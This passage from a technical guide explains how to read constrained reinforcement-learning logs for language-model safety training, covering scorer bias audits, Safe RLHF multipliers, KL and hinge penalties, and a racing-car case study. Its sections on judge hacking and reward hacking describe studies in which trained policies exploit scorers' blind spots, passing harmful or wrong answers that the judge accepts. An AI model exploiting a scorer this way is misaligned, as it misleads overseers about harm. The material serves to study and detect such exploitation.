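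| Scores in the constraint | Average reported harm in training | Harm and refusal multipliers, one seed | Held-out harm, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated, $p^{0.3}$ | 0.46 | 10.0 and 10.0 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 and 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Isotonic map | 0.25 | 1.84 and 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, $p^3$ | 0.05 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 12.2% |

The labelled rate was about 0.19. Inflation therefore gave a bias of about 0.27 and an effective limit of −17%, and both multipliers hit their cap. Deflation gave a bias of −0.14 and an effective limit of 24%, and both multipliers returned to zero. All three seeds reached the predicted state in both cases. The deflated run had the most harm, even though its log looked the cleanest, with both limits met from the first updates.

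The isotonic map succeeded here partly because it overestimated the harm rate. On labelled responses held out from fitting, its estimate was 0.25 when the true rate was 0.21. That bias of 0.04 tightened the effective limit to about 6%, so the lower harm does not show that the map was more accurate than the unchanged scores.

### How far the study reaches

Nearly all of Han's evidence comes from one small model, and 80 updates may be too few for the multiplier to settle. In one calibrated run, the judge labelled every training response. Over the last 20 updates, it labelled 3.2% of the responses to harmful prompts as harmful. The mapped scores stayed within 0.03 of the labels, so reported harm was well below the limit and the harm multiplier was probably still falling. The policy had reduced harm further than the limit required, a case the proposition does not cover.

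The same judge model supplied the labels for the map and for the final test, so its errors could affect both. A map fitted to a different model's labels gave a similar harm rate, 6.6% instead of 6.1%. A stricter judge that also saw the images confirmed that calibration helped, finding 20.8% harm with raw scores and 12.6% with calibrated ones. These rates were much higher than the text judge's 12.7% and 7.1%. Han also had one person label 200 responses, and the text judge caught 72% of those the annotator considered harmful. The differences between runs are therefore better established than any single rate.

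The limits also apply to the training prompts, not the held-out ones. The 8.9% harm on held-out prompts without limits therefore doesn't show that the harm constraint is slack, even though it is below the 10% limit. On the training prompts, reported harm was still 23% at the end of an unconstrained run with Jev.

### Why good ranking is not enough

Developers usually choose scorers by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every probability leaves it unchanged, but in Han's test cubing switched the constraint off. The open scorer that overstated refusal by 0.16 had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for harm, nearly as good as Jev's.

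A high AUROC does not guarantee useful comparisons for GRPO. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to every response about weapons and 0.1 to every response about insults. If responses about weapons are usually harmful and responses about insults usually aren't, AUROC is high. But all the responses to any one prompt get the same score, so the penalty has no effect on the policy.

The average error rate can mislead in a similar way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain range of the right one. Halving that range and placing it entirely on one side of the right answer made the outcome worse, because every accepted error then pushed the model in the same direction.

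A scorer for a constraint must be accurate on average over the policy's own responses, and it must also distinguish between answers to the same prompt. Neither property implies the other. For example, a scorer that gives every response 0.19 when the true rate is 0.19 is unbiased, but the policy can't learn from it which responses are less harmful.

### A labelling audit

An engineer can check the average during training as follows:

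1. Draw a random sample of responses from the last few updates, separately for each constraint. Label them without looking at their scores.
2. Estimate the bias by averaging the difference between each reported cost $c_i$ and its label $z_i$ (1 for harm, 0 otherwise). If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, then
$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$
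3. Subtract $\hat b$ from the limit. If the result is below the lowest rate that any policy can reach, the multiplier should climb. If it is above the labelled rate of an unconstrained run, the multiplier should fall to zero. In between, it should settle at a positive value.
4. Compare the prediction with the log. If they agree, use labelled rates in place of recorded cost to decide whether the constraint is binding or slack. If they disagree, the multiplier may not have had time to settle, the bias may have changed, or there may be a fault in the update.
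5. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

The number of labels needed depends on how close the effective limit is to a boundary. Suppose 200 labels give a refusal bias of 0.16 and $s$ is 0.25. The standard error is 0.018, and the 95% interval for the effective limit runs from about −9% to −3%. Every value in that interval is unreachable, so 200 labels are enough to predict that the limit can't be met. If 200 labels instead give a harm bias of −0.05 and $s$ is 0.3, the interval runs from 11% to 19%. With an unconstrained rate of 15%, the engineer can't predict whether the multiplier will settle or fall to zero, and halving the interval takes four times as many labels. The standard error should also allow for repeated prompts, because several answers to one prompt carry less information than the same number of answers to different prompts.

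Repeating the audit matters because the bias moves even if the scorer's reliability doesn't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the bias of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. In terms of harm, if the judge catches a share $q$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, it reports $qh + f(1-h)$, so

$$b = f - (1 - q + f)\,h.$$

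With $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the bias is −0.075 when 50% of responses are harmful, zero when 20% are, and +0.045 when 2% are. The recorded cost is therefore too low early in training and too high later. A limit of 4% would be unreachable with this judge, because even a harmless policy would have a recorded cost of 5%.

The judge's reliability can also change during training. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge separated right from wrong answers by two models. On biology questions, the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other, and applying the same correction to both could make the worse one look better. A policy late in training may differ from its early version as much as those two models differ from each other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable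 verifiers, recommends measuring the verifiers' errors on the policy's own outputs as training proceeds.

### When the policy exploits the scorer

Training can increase the bias by favouring responses that the scorer gets wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Wang calibrated each judge on true labels before training and left it unchanged. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

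If the cost were the rate of wrong answers, the logged cost would fall from 43% to 9% while the true rate rose from 67% to 75%, so a 10% limit would appear satisfied. The strongest judge did better, but the share of the same model's wrong answers that it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%. The calibration from before training would miss gaps this large, but even 100 fresh labels would expose them.

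Smaller blind spots are harder to find. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses training loops in which a fixed checker corrects only the errors it detects. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and the checker misses a fifth of those. Recorded harm starts at 16% of responses and can fall to zero, but the missed 4% remains unless the model generalises from the corrections.

Real runs can end up on either side of that 4%. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with Jev's harm probability in the reward and no constraint. On human-labelled test responses, Jev's probabilities were off by only 0.014 on average, but it confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) as safe. These findings are compatible because if 1,500 responses each get a well-calibrated harm probability of 0.02, about 30 of them are harmful. Training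 can then make harmful responses that Jev rates as safe much more common than they were in the test set.

In 11 runs that used the probability itself as the reward, training reduced the harm that Jev confidently missed, according to a second judge. In the main run, this missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. It fell more slowly than the harm Jev caught, so its share of the remaining harm grew. An engineer who tracked only that share would have wrongly concluded that the policy was exploiting Jev.

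A different reward, which rounded Jev's probability to a yes or no at 0.5, did seem to cause exploitation. Confidently missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two seeds. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the problem did not show up on that benchmark. This matters for constraints because a limit on a rate often uses the same kind of yes-or-no cost.

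A random audit would probably miss a change of that size, since 1.5 points is only three extra responses in a sample of 200. It is more efficient to label mainly responses with low recorded cost and weight the results to represent the whole batch. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks only prompts where the trained model's answer earned more reward than the original model's, and counts how many of those answers exploit the scorer.

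The result also depends on who labels the responses. In two of the probability-reward runs, human annotators marked as harmful ten responses that the scorer had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten, so a strong model can miss the same harmful responses as the scorer. The human labels were also uncertain, because the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance and never both marked the same confidently passed response as harmful on first reading. Some of the scorer's apparent misses may therefore reflect an unclear definition of harm. Only 13% of the confidently passed responses that the second judge had flagged were harmful according to the final human labels. Lee, Moon and colleagues did no human audit of the yes-or-no runs.

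The reward also affects which of the scorer's misses matter. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) filtered a language model's responses with a safety model, then picked the remaining response that a reward model scored highest. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the share of harmful picks from 9.1% to 13.4%. With the same filter but another reward model, the same increase lowered the share to 6.8%. The experiment involved selection rather than training, but it shows that a filter's accuracy alone does not determine how much harm gets through.

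An engineer can estimate in advance which blind spot the policy will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplied how often a model produced each type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the type with the highest product. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only six. For a safety cost, suppose each update uses 256 responses. If one kind of harm appears in 2% of them and the scorer misses it 60% of the time, it goes unpenalised about three times per update. A kind that appears in 0.2% and is always missed goes unpenalised about once every two updates, so the first kind deserves attention sooner.

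This evidence comes mostly from loopholes that Lyu and colleagues planted by fine-tuning, because the original model almost never produced them. The product also predicts only the first exploit, not those that replace it later.

### Harms the cost leaves out

All these errors concern a harm that the cost was supposed to include. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes them from omitted objectives, where nobody specified the hazard. It points out that simulating the constraint's costs cannot reveal a hazard of this kind.

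*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an agent on a 6 × 6 grid that must reach a goal with a box in the way. Pushing the box straight down gives a visible score of 45, and a detour that pushes it sideways gives 43. A hidden score that includes the side effect is 35 for the direct route and 43 for the detour. If a constraint capped collisions with walls, both routes could have a cost of zero. In that case, the multiplier would stay at zero and the agent would choose the direct route.

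The labelling audit would not catch a harm that the cost signal omits. People who check each episode for collisions would agree with the software every time, and the estimated bias would be zero. Labellers can find an omitted harm only if it is visible to them and they also answer an open question, such as whether anything in the episode was harmful.

Language models can also lose qualities that nobody measures. In the experiments by Lee, Moon and colleagues, the basic reward covered harm and refusals but not the quality of answers. All 15 checkpoints of the Llama model trained this way lost to the original model in a comparison of ordinary answers. After the team added a helpfulness score to the reward, the trained model won 59% of comparisons with one seed and 53% with the other. Harm labels alone would have shown only the improvement in safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes such neglect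 as a form of reward hacking that requires no malicious intent.

Sometimes the multiplier is updated from a cost measurement that includes harm missing from the policy's training signal. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents inside a learned simulator that predicts cost, but they update the multiplier from the cost of real episodes. This compensates for a simulator that misestimates every cost by the same factor. If the simulator in the two-action example predicts half of every cost, the multiplier settles at 0.343 instead of 0.171, and the policy still meets the true limit.

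Raising the multiplier can't correct a simulator that fails to distinguish the actions. If the predicted cost is 5 for both, the penalty is the same for both whatever the multiplier, and the policy always takes the risk. With a limit of 25, the real cost stays at 40 and the multiplier keeps rising, as it would for an unreachable limit. Comparing predicted and real costs separately for each action reveals the fault, and the remedy is to retrain the cost model.

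## Reading the logs of language-model training

Language-model training often applies several penalties at once, some with no stated limit. The designers may fix a limit and let the weight adjust during training, or fix the weight and let the amount of remaining harm vary. The curve to read depends on which they chose.

A common penalty is on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

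| Kind of penalty | Fixed in advance | What to read in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit multiplier (Safe RLHF) | Limit | Multiplier and margin |
| Fixed KL penalty | Weight | Drift from the reference model |
| Adaptive KL controller | Target for the drift | Weight and drift |
| Hinge penalty | Limit and weight | Share of updates in which the penalty is active |
| Safety score in the reward | Weight | Harm rate, and share of prompts whose answers differ in safety |

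### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments.

The cost model learns from rankings of harmfulness and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, with harmful answers above it and harmless ones below. The team originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. A limit on the average still allows some harmful answers, though a lower limit leaves less room for them.

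Training started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and ran for three rounds. Each round used new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model to find new harmful prompts.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size of the multiplier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
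| KL coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safe and unsafe labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On a fixed set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The training curves of different rounds can't be compared in this way, because a new cost model can have a different zero point, the prompts change, and each round measures drift from the previous round's model.

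### A multiplier on a logarithmic scale

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C - d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $J_C$ is a moving average of recent costs. For small steps, this lowers $1/\lambda$ by about $\alpha(J_C - d)$. The running total of violations is therefore in $1/\lambda$, whereas under the textbook update it is in $\lambda$ itself.

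This makes the multiplier rise much faster than it falls. With the first round's settings and a cost 5 above the limit, the multiplier goes from 1 to 1.9 in 10 updates, 5.3 in 17 and 188 in 22. With a cost 5 below the limit, it falls from 1 to only 0.47 in 22 updates. It takes about 180 updates to reach 0.1 and almost 2,000 to reach 0.01.

A sudden late climb in the multiplier therefore does not mean that the violation is getting worse, and a small multiplier that persists for hundreds of updates is not evidence of a binding constraint. Plotting $1/\lambda$ avoids both mistakes, because a steady margin then appears as a straight line that rises with slope $\alpha$ times the margin.

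The multiplier also changes the effect of the KL penalty. Safe RLHF puts half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost, then divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $c$ the cost model's, the policy maximises the average of

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{KL},$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Per unit of reward, the KL penalty has a weight of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.05 at a multiplier of zero, 0.1 at 1 and 0.5 at 9. A rising multiplier therefore also holds the model closer to the reference model.

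Setting the multiplier to zero in the unconstrained run removes the penalty on harm, but it also halves the KL weight relative to a run with a multiplier of 1. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 would compensate.

### What the published curve supports

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier and the moving average of cost for the first round. According to the paper, the multiplier shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids over-optimising for safety.

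While cost is above the limit, the curve shows only that the model has not yet met the constraint. Once cost is below the limit and the multiplier is falling, the point where the multiplier stops falling would normally show whether the constraint is slack or binding. Here the multiplier falls so slowly that the run may end before it reaches that point.

The paper's comparison with fixed weights is more informative. The team trained models on reward minus $\nu$ times cost, with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The run at 0.01 is almost unconstrained. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. The constraint was therefore probably binding. However, the comparison uses GPT-4's judgments of each model against Alpaca-7B, which do not show whether the run at 0.01 had an average cost above zero.

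Weights of 1 and 2 also gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The paper attributes this to the multiplier's ability to adapt. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well, because a line with the right slope touches a concave frontier at the constrained optimum. The best weight may lie between those tested. The adaptive run may also have followed a better path through training, as the plain update did in many of Spoor and colleagues' robot tasks. The KL penalty is a third possible cause, because the fixed-weight objective is not divided by $1+\nu$. If the KL coefficient was the same in every run, the penalty had almost no influence at a weight of 100.

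### Safe RLHF-V and a multiplier that ends at zero

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that take images as well as text. The ordinary multiplier update could make these models collapse, so the team capped the multiplier. They describe the training curve in stages:

| Stage | Multiplier | Cost | What the stage supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | Climbs quickly to the cap | Above the limit | No verdict yet |
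| Plateau | Stays at the cap | Unsafe answers gradually become rarer | Slow learning, a low cap or an unreachable limit |
| Oscillation | Swings with reward and cost | Near the limit | Binding |
| Convergence | Falls to zero | Stable | Slack |

The last two stages seem to contradict each other. One explanation is that the penalty had a lasting effect, as in the two-action run, where the policy almost stopped taking the risk and did not resume when the multiplier returned to zero.

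The paper's results for models trained on helpfulness alone support this explanation. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. On MM-SafetyBench, a test with harmful image-and-text prompts, Qwen2-VL-7B won 47.7% of the safety comparisons after training on helpfulness alone and 78.0% after Safe RLHF-V. The constraint therefore appears to have changed the final model. Settling whether the constraint was binding would also require scoring the helpfulness-only model with the cost model and comparing the result with the limit.

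The method was also robust to the starting multiplier. When Ji and colleagues held the multiplier fixed, the results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When they updated it during training, helpfulness and safety win rates both ended near 70% whatever the starting value. In *SafeDojo*'s much shorter runs, however, the starting value strongly affected the result.

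However, the paper gives two update rules. The main text adds the violation to the multiplier and limits the result to between zero and the cap. The appendix uses Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, under which a multiplier can approach zero but never reach it. An engineer would have to check which rule the code uses before deciding whether a final value near zero means the penalty has gone or is still fading.

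### KL penalties without a limit

A fixed KL penalty changes the objective to

$$J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. This has the form of a Lagrangian with KL as the cost and $\beta$ as the multiplier, but with no limit. The constraint is implicit, and its limit is whatever drift the run ends with.

In the two-action example, suppose the reference policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds of the risky action by $e^{6/\beta}$, since the risky action earns 6 more than the safe one. The results are as follows, with KL in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms:

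| KL coefficient | Risky share | KL from the reference | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 5.99 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 8.14 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 10.00 |

A coefficient of 2 gives the same policy as a limit of 1 nat. Any limit above 2.30 nats would be slack, because the policy never drifts further than that even without a penalty.

A fixed coefficient sets no limit on KL, so a rising KL curve is not a violation. The curve levels off when another nat of drift would add only $\beta$ units of reward, and that level depends on the scale of the reward. If a new reward model doubles every score, a coefficient of 4 has the same effect as 2 did before. If the coefficient stays the same, the final KL in the example rises fivefold. A change in KL between two runs can therefore come from the reward model alone.

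An adaptive KL controller restores the limit. The designer sets a target $T$, and a common version of the update is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + k\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - T}{T},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)\right).$$

Here "clip" restricts the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2, and $k$ is a gain, for example 0.1. The limit on drift is binding if KL settles at the target and the coefficient levels off, and slack if KL stays below the target while the coefficient keeps shrinking.

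Because the error is clipped, a gain of 0.1 changes the coefficient by at most 2% per update, so the size of the change doesn't show whether KL is 20% above the target or five times the target. A tenfold fall in the coefficient takes at least 114 updates, so a slack limit can still have a substantial coefficient at the end of a short run.

The KL figure's units and the sampling settings both need checking. Some logs report KL per token and others per answer, and 0.04 nats per token is 10 nats for an answer of 250 tokens. Safe RLHF generated its training answers with a penalty on repeated words and a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common. Unless the code applies the same settings when calculating probabilities, the logged average is not the KL divergence of the policy that wrote the answers, and it can be negative.

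### Whether KL measures the right thing

One purpose of the penalty is to keep the model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. Beyond that range, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using an 8-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then trained Alpaca-7B on the proxy's scores.

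One study compared KL penalties with several coefficients against its own method, BSPO, which penalises tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. With KL penalties, over-optimisation began fairly close to the starting model, whereas BSPO avoided it further away. KL is therefore a poor measure of when the reward model becomes unreliable. A KL limit tight enough to be safe under ordinary training also rules out good answers further from the starting model, so it is misspecified as a constraint on over-optimisation.

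The number of unlikely tokens in each answer is a more direct measure. In one experiment, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when answers contained no unlikely tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained some. Under the other training methods, the count rose sharply as over-optimisation began.

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL term. One argument for this is that a program checking answers to mathematics problems doesn't become less accurate as the model drifts, so there is less reason to limit drift. Dropping the term sets the multiplier on drift to zero. The clipping in PPO and GRPO restrains single updates but doesn't limit total drift.

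The KL penalty may also have been preserving useful behaviors of the reference model, such as refusing dangerous requests. If so, dropping it removes an unwritten safety constraint. Logging KL at occasional checkpoints shows how far the model drifts from the reference without the penalty. Comparing harm and refusals with and without the penalty shows whether it had been preserving safety.

### Limits on the reward model's score

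Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses over-optimisation by limiting the reward model's score. It looks for the score beyond which a higher reward no longer means better answers. It then treats that score as the constraint and trains the model to reach it while minimising drift, measured by KL divergence.

Dai, Chen and colleagues reimplemented the method with one learned reward model. They first ran PPO several times on the proxy's scores alone, noted where the gold score began to fall, and used the most cautious of these points as the target. The training signal was

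$$A = (1-\mu)\,A_{\text{KL}} + \mu\,A_R,$$

where $A_{\text{KL}}$ is the advantage for staying close to the reference model, $A_R$ is the advantage for the proxy's score, and $\mu$ is the multiplier.

The score has to equal the target, so $\mu$ can be negative, and training then pushes the score down. When $\mu$ is zero, training only minimises drift, which would return the model to its starting score, so a zero value does not indicate a slack constraint. To hold a higher score, $\mu$ has to settle above zero, and $(1-\mu)/\mu$ then acts as the KL coefficient. In the two-action example, a target return of 8.14 gives $\mu = 1/3$, equivalent to a coefficient of 2.

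The original method keeps $\mu$ between −1 and 1 by passing an accumulated value through the tanh function, which flattens at both ends. The reimplementation used large batches and therefore made few updates, and the multiplier stayed high for too long after the model met the constraint. The team replaced tanh with clipping.

A tanh multiplier can take much longer to fall than a clipped one. If the accumulated value has reached 3, tanh gives a multiplier of 0.995, and the accumulated value has to fall by 2.45 to lower the multiplier to 0.5. A multiplier clipped at 1 has to fall by only 0.5. If the gradient also passes through the tanh, whose slope at 3 is about 0.01, the fall takes roughly 100 times as long as with clipping. The log would then show a high multiplier on a satisfied constraint for most of the run, purely because of the shape of tanh.

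Even with clipping, quality as measured by the gold score kept changing while the proxy score stayed near its target. One likely reason is that the team found the target in runs that maximised the proxy score. A run that also minimises drift can reach the same proxy score with different answers, which may differ in quality. An engineer who saw only the proxy score and the multiplier would have thought the constraint was working as intended.

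### Hinge penalties

A hinge penalty has a fixed weight but applies only when cost exceeds the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use the objective

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Since $\lambda$ never moves, the useful record is whether the penalty was active in each update. Let $\phi$ be the share of updates in which it was. At a binding limit, reward pushes cost up until the penalty switches on and pushes it back down. These pushes balance when

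$$g_R = \phi\,\lambda\,g_C,$$

so $\phi\lambda$ estimates the optimal multiplier. In the two-action example with a limit of 25 and small gradient steps, the result depends on the weight:

| Fixed weight | Share of updates with an active penalty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 40 |
| 1 | 17.1% | About 25 |
| 30 | 0.57% | About 25 |

A penalty that is always active is too weak or has an unreachable limit. A penalty that is sometimes active suggests that the constraint is binding, and a penalty that is never active suggests that it is slack.

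Noise and gradient clipping can distort the share of updates in which the penalty is active. If the true average cost is 5 below the limit and batch averages have a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is active in 31% of updates even though the policy meets the limit. Gradient clipping reduces the effect of a large penalty weight, so the penalty has to be active more often to hold the same limit. The average margin helps to identify the noisy case, as it does for an ordinary multiplier.

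The paper proves that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the best constrained return is not negative; otherwise the required weight can be twice as large. The bound is cautious, since it requires a weight of 10 to keep the excess to at most 1 in the two-action example, where any weight above 0.171 makes the best policy meet the limit exactly.

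Pandit and colleagues also varied the weight in training. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training) were still unsafe. With the weight fixed at 30, every answer was in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped.

That drop is surprising, because a hinge penalty is zero below the limit. Once the weight is large enough, increasing it further should not make the best policy less helpful. Occasional large penalty updates may have driven the policy well below the limit. If so, the log would show a wide margin and a penalty that was rarely active. If the penalty was often active despite a wide margin, noisy batches would be a better explanation.

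Another experiment separated the effect of the hinge from that of the team's new cost model. Human evaluators judged the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The hinge penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. A penalty that switches on and off depends on the cost model to place answers on the correct side of the limit, so it may benefit especially from a more accurate cost model.

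The size of the old model's error is uncertain. Pandit and colleagues found that it marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe and caught all 534 unsafe ones, but Safe RLHF's own tests gave accuracies of 84.5% or more. With the error rates Pandit and colleagues found, a model could reach 84.5% only if about 83% of the test answers were unsafe. It seems likelier that the two tests used different thresholds or versions of the cost model.

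### Safety rewards and prompts with no safety gradient

A simpler design adds a safety score to the reward with a fixed weight. Like a fixed KL penalty, this sets no limit, so the constraint has no margin and is neither binding nor slack. The log can still show whether the safety score is able to influence training.

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers have the same safety score, the prompt gives no safety gradient, and raising the safety weight doesn't help.

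The share of prompts whose answers differ in safety is therefore worth logging. If each answer to a prompt is independently harmful with probability $h$ and the group has $n$ answers, the chance that the group contains both safe and harmful ones is

$$1 - h^n - (1-h)^n.$$

| Chance that an answer is harmful | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |
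| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The safety gradient shrinks as the model improves. If harm and the share of mixed groups fall together, the model is learning from the safety score and running out of examples to learn from.

A low share of mixed groups alongside a high harm rate is a worse sign. Suppose 20% of all answers are harmful and each group has eight answers. If every prompt carried the same risk, 83% of groups would be mixed. If only 10% are, most of the harm must come from prompts that the model almost always answers harmfully, and the safety score can't correct those. Larger groups may occasionally include a safe answer to learn from. Another option is to train on examples of safe answers first.

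The choice of model and prompts affects this from the start. Dai, Pan and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, and Han selected harmful training prompts on the same principle.

With continuous scores, safety scores vary within almost every group, but much of the variation may be noise. Standardising safety scores on their own turns 0.011 and 0.013 into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. The count of groups that vary should therefore include only those whose scores differ by more than the scorer's typical error. Some training code discards groups in which every answer has the same total reward, so an engineer should record the share of groups that vary before that step.

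### Behaviour tracked across a run

Instead of a multiplier, a developer may publish a curve of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals or reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly). If the prompts and judge stay fixed, the curve can show when the behaviour changed and how far the model has moved from its starting point, but not how much of the change came from the safety constraint.

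Ji and colleagues report that after Safe RLHF-V training, LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, won 72.0% of safety comparisons with the original model on MM-SafetyBench, 22 points better than an even split. Training on helpfulness alone reached 64.9%, so about two thirds of the improvement occurred without any safety term. For Qwen2-VL-7B on the same test, helpfulness training slightly reduced safety, so the result for one model can't replace the missing comparison on another.

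The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF shows that the whole procedure produced a much safer model than Alpaca-7B. It does not measure the effect of the constraint alone, because the procedure also included three rounds of new data, new prompts and new reward models.

The number of checkpoints also matters. In a separate experiment, Dai, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human judges and converted its comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Under ordinary PPO, the rating rose from 1,178 at the start to 1,182 at step 79, then fell to 1,164 at step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. The paper calls the later drop severe, but the final model still won 46.8% of comparisons with the starting model. Even with 500 comparisons, the 95% interval would be about 4 percentage points either side, so the final model may have been no worse than the original. BSPO's rating rose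 to 1,225 and then 1,254, which is clearer evidence of a difference between the methods.

A training log that includes a curve of harmful answers should also include curves of refusals on harmless prompts and of answer quality, because a model can become safer by refusing everything or by giving vague, useless answers.

If a full unconstrained run is too expensive, a developer can add the constraint partway through training and continue a second copy of the same checkpoint without it. The copies share the same training up to that point, so a later difference in harm that is larger than random variation would explain is evidence that the constraint had an effect. If both copies have similar returns and an average cost below the limit, the constraint was probably slack over that part of training.

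## A full reading of one published set of logs

Tetteh and Fleming published two conflicting readings of largely the same racing-car runs within three months, so the runs are a good case for applying the earlier checks in order. Their June 2026 paper concluded that an image-based warning signal had made training safer. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) found that the signal had almost no effect. They plan to release the logs once the paper is accepted. Until then, outsiders can compare the published figures with each other but can't repeat the analysis.

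### The task and the warning signal

In the task, FormulaOne-L2, a simulated car has to reach seven goals in turn on a walled track with 200 road barriers. Reward grows as the car approaches its current goal, and reaching the goal earns a bonus of 10. Each step in contact with a barrier or wall adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, so the cost limit of 25 allows one second of contact. Cost measures how long contact lasts, not how many crashes occur, so a car stuck against a barrier for 12 seconds has a cost of 300.

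The warning came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. It compared images of the track with four descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and four of safe driving. The policy never saw the images, but the scores entered training in two places. The software added a tenth of the safe-driving score to the reward at every step as a shaping bonus. It also added the epoch's average danger score, $\bar c$, to the violation in the multiplier update:

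$$g = (J_C - 25) + 0.01\,(\bar c - 0.5).$$

The idea was that the multiplier would rise when the car was heading for a barrier, before the collision produced any cost.

Three groups of runs test the parts of this design. Each group has three seeds, and each run lasts 50 epochs of 20 episodes, except for one run without the warning that stopped at epoch 39. In the gated runs, the software shrank the shaping bonus whenever CLIP's safe and dangerous scores were close.

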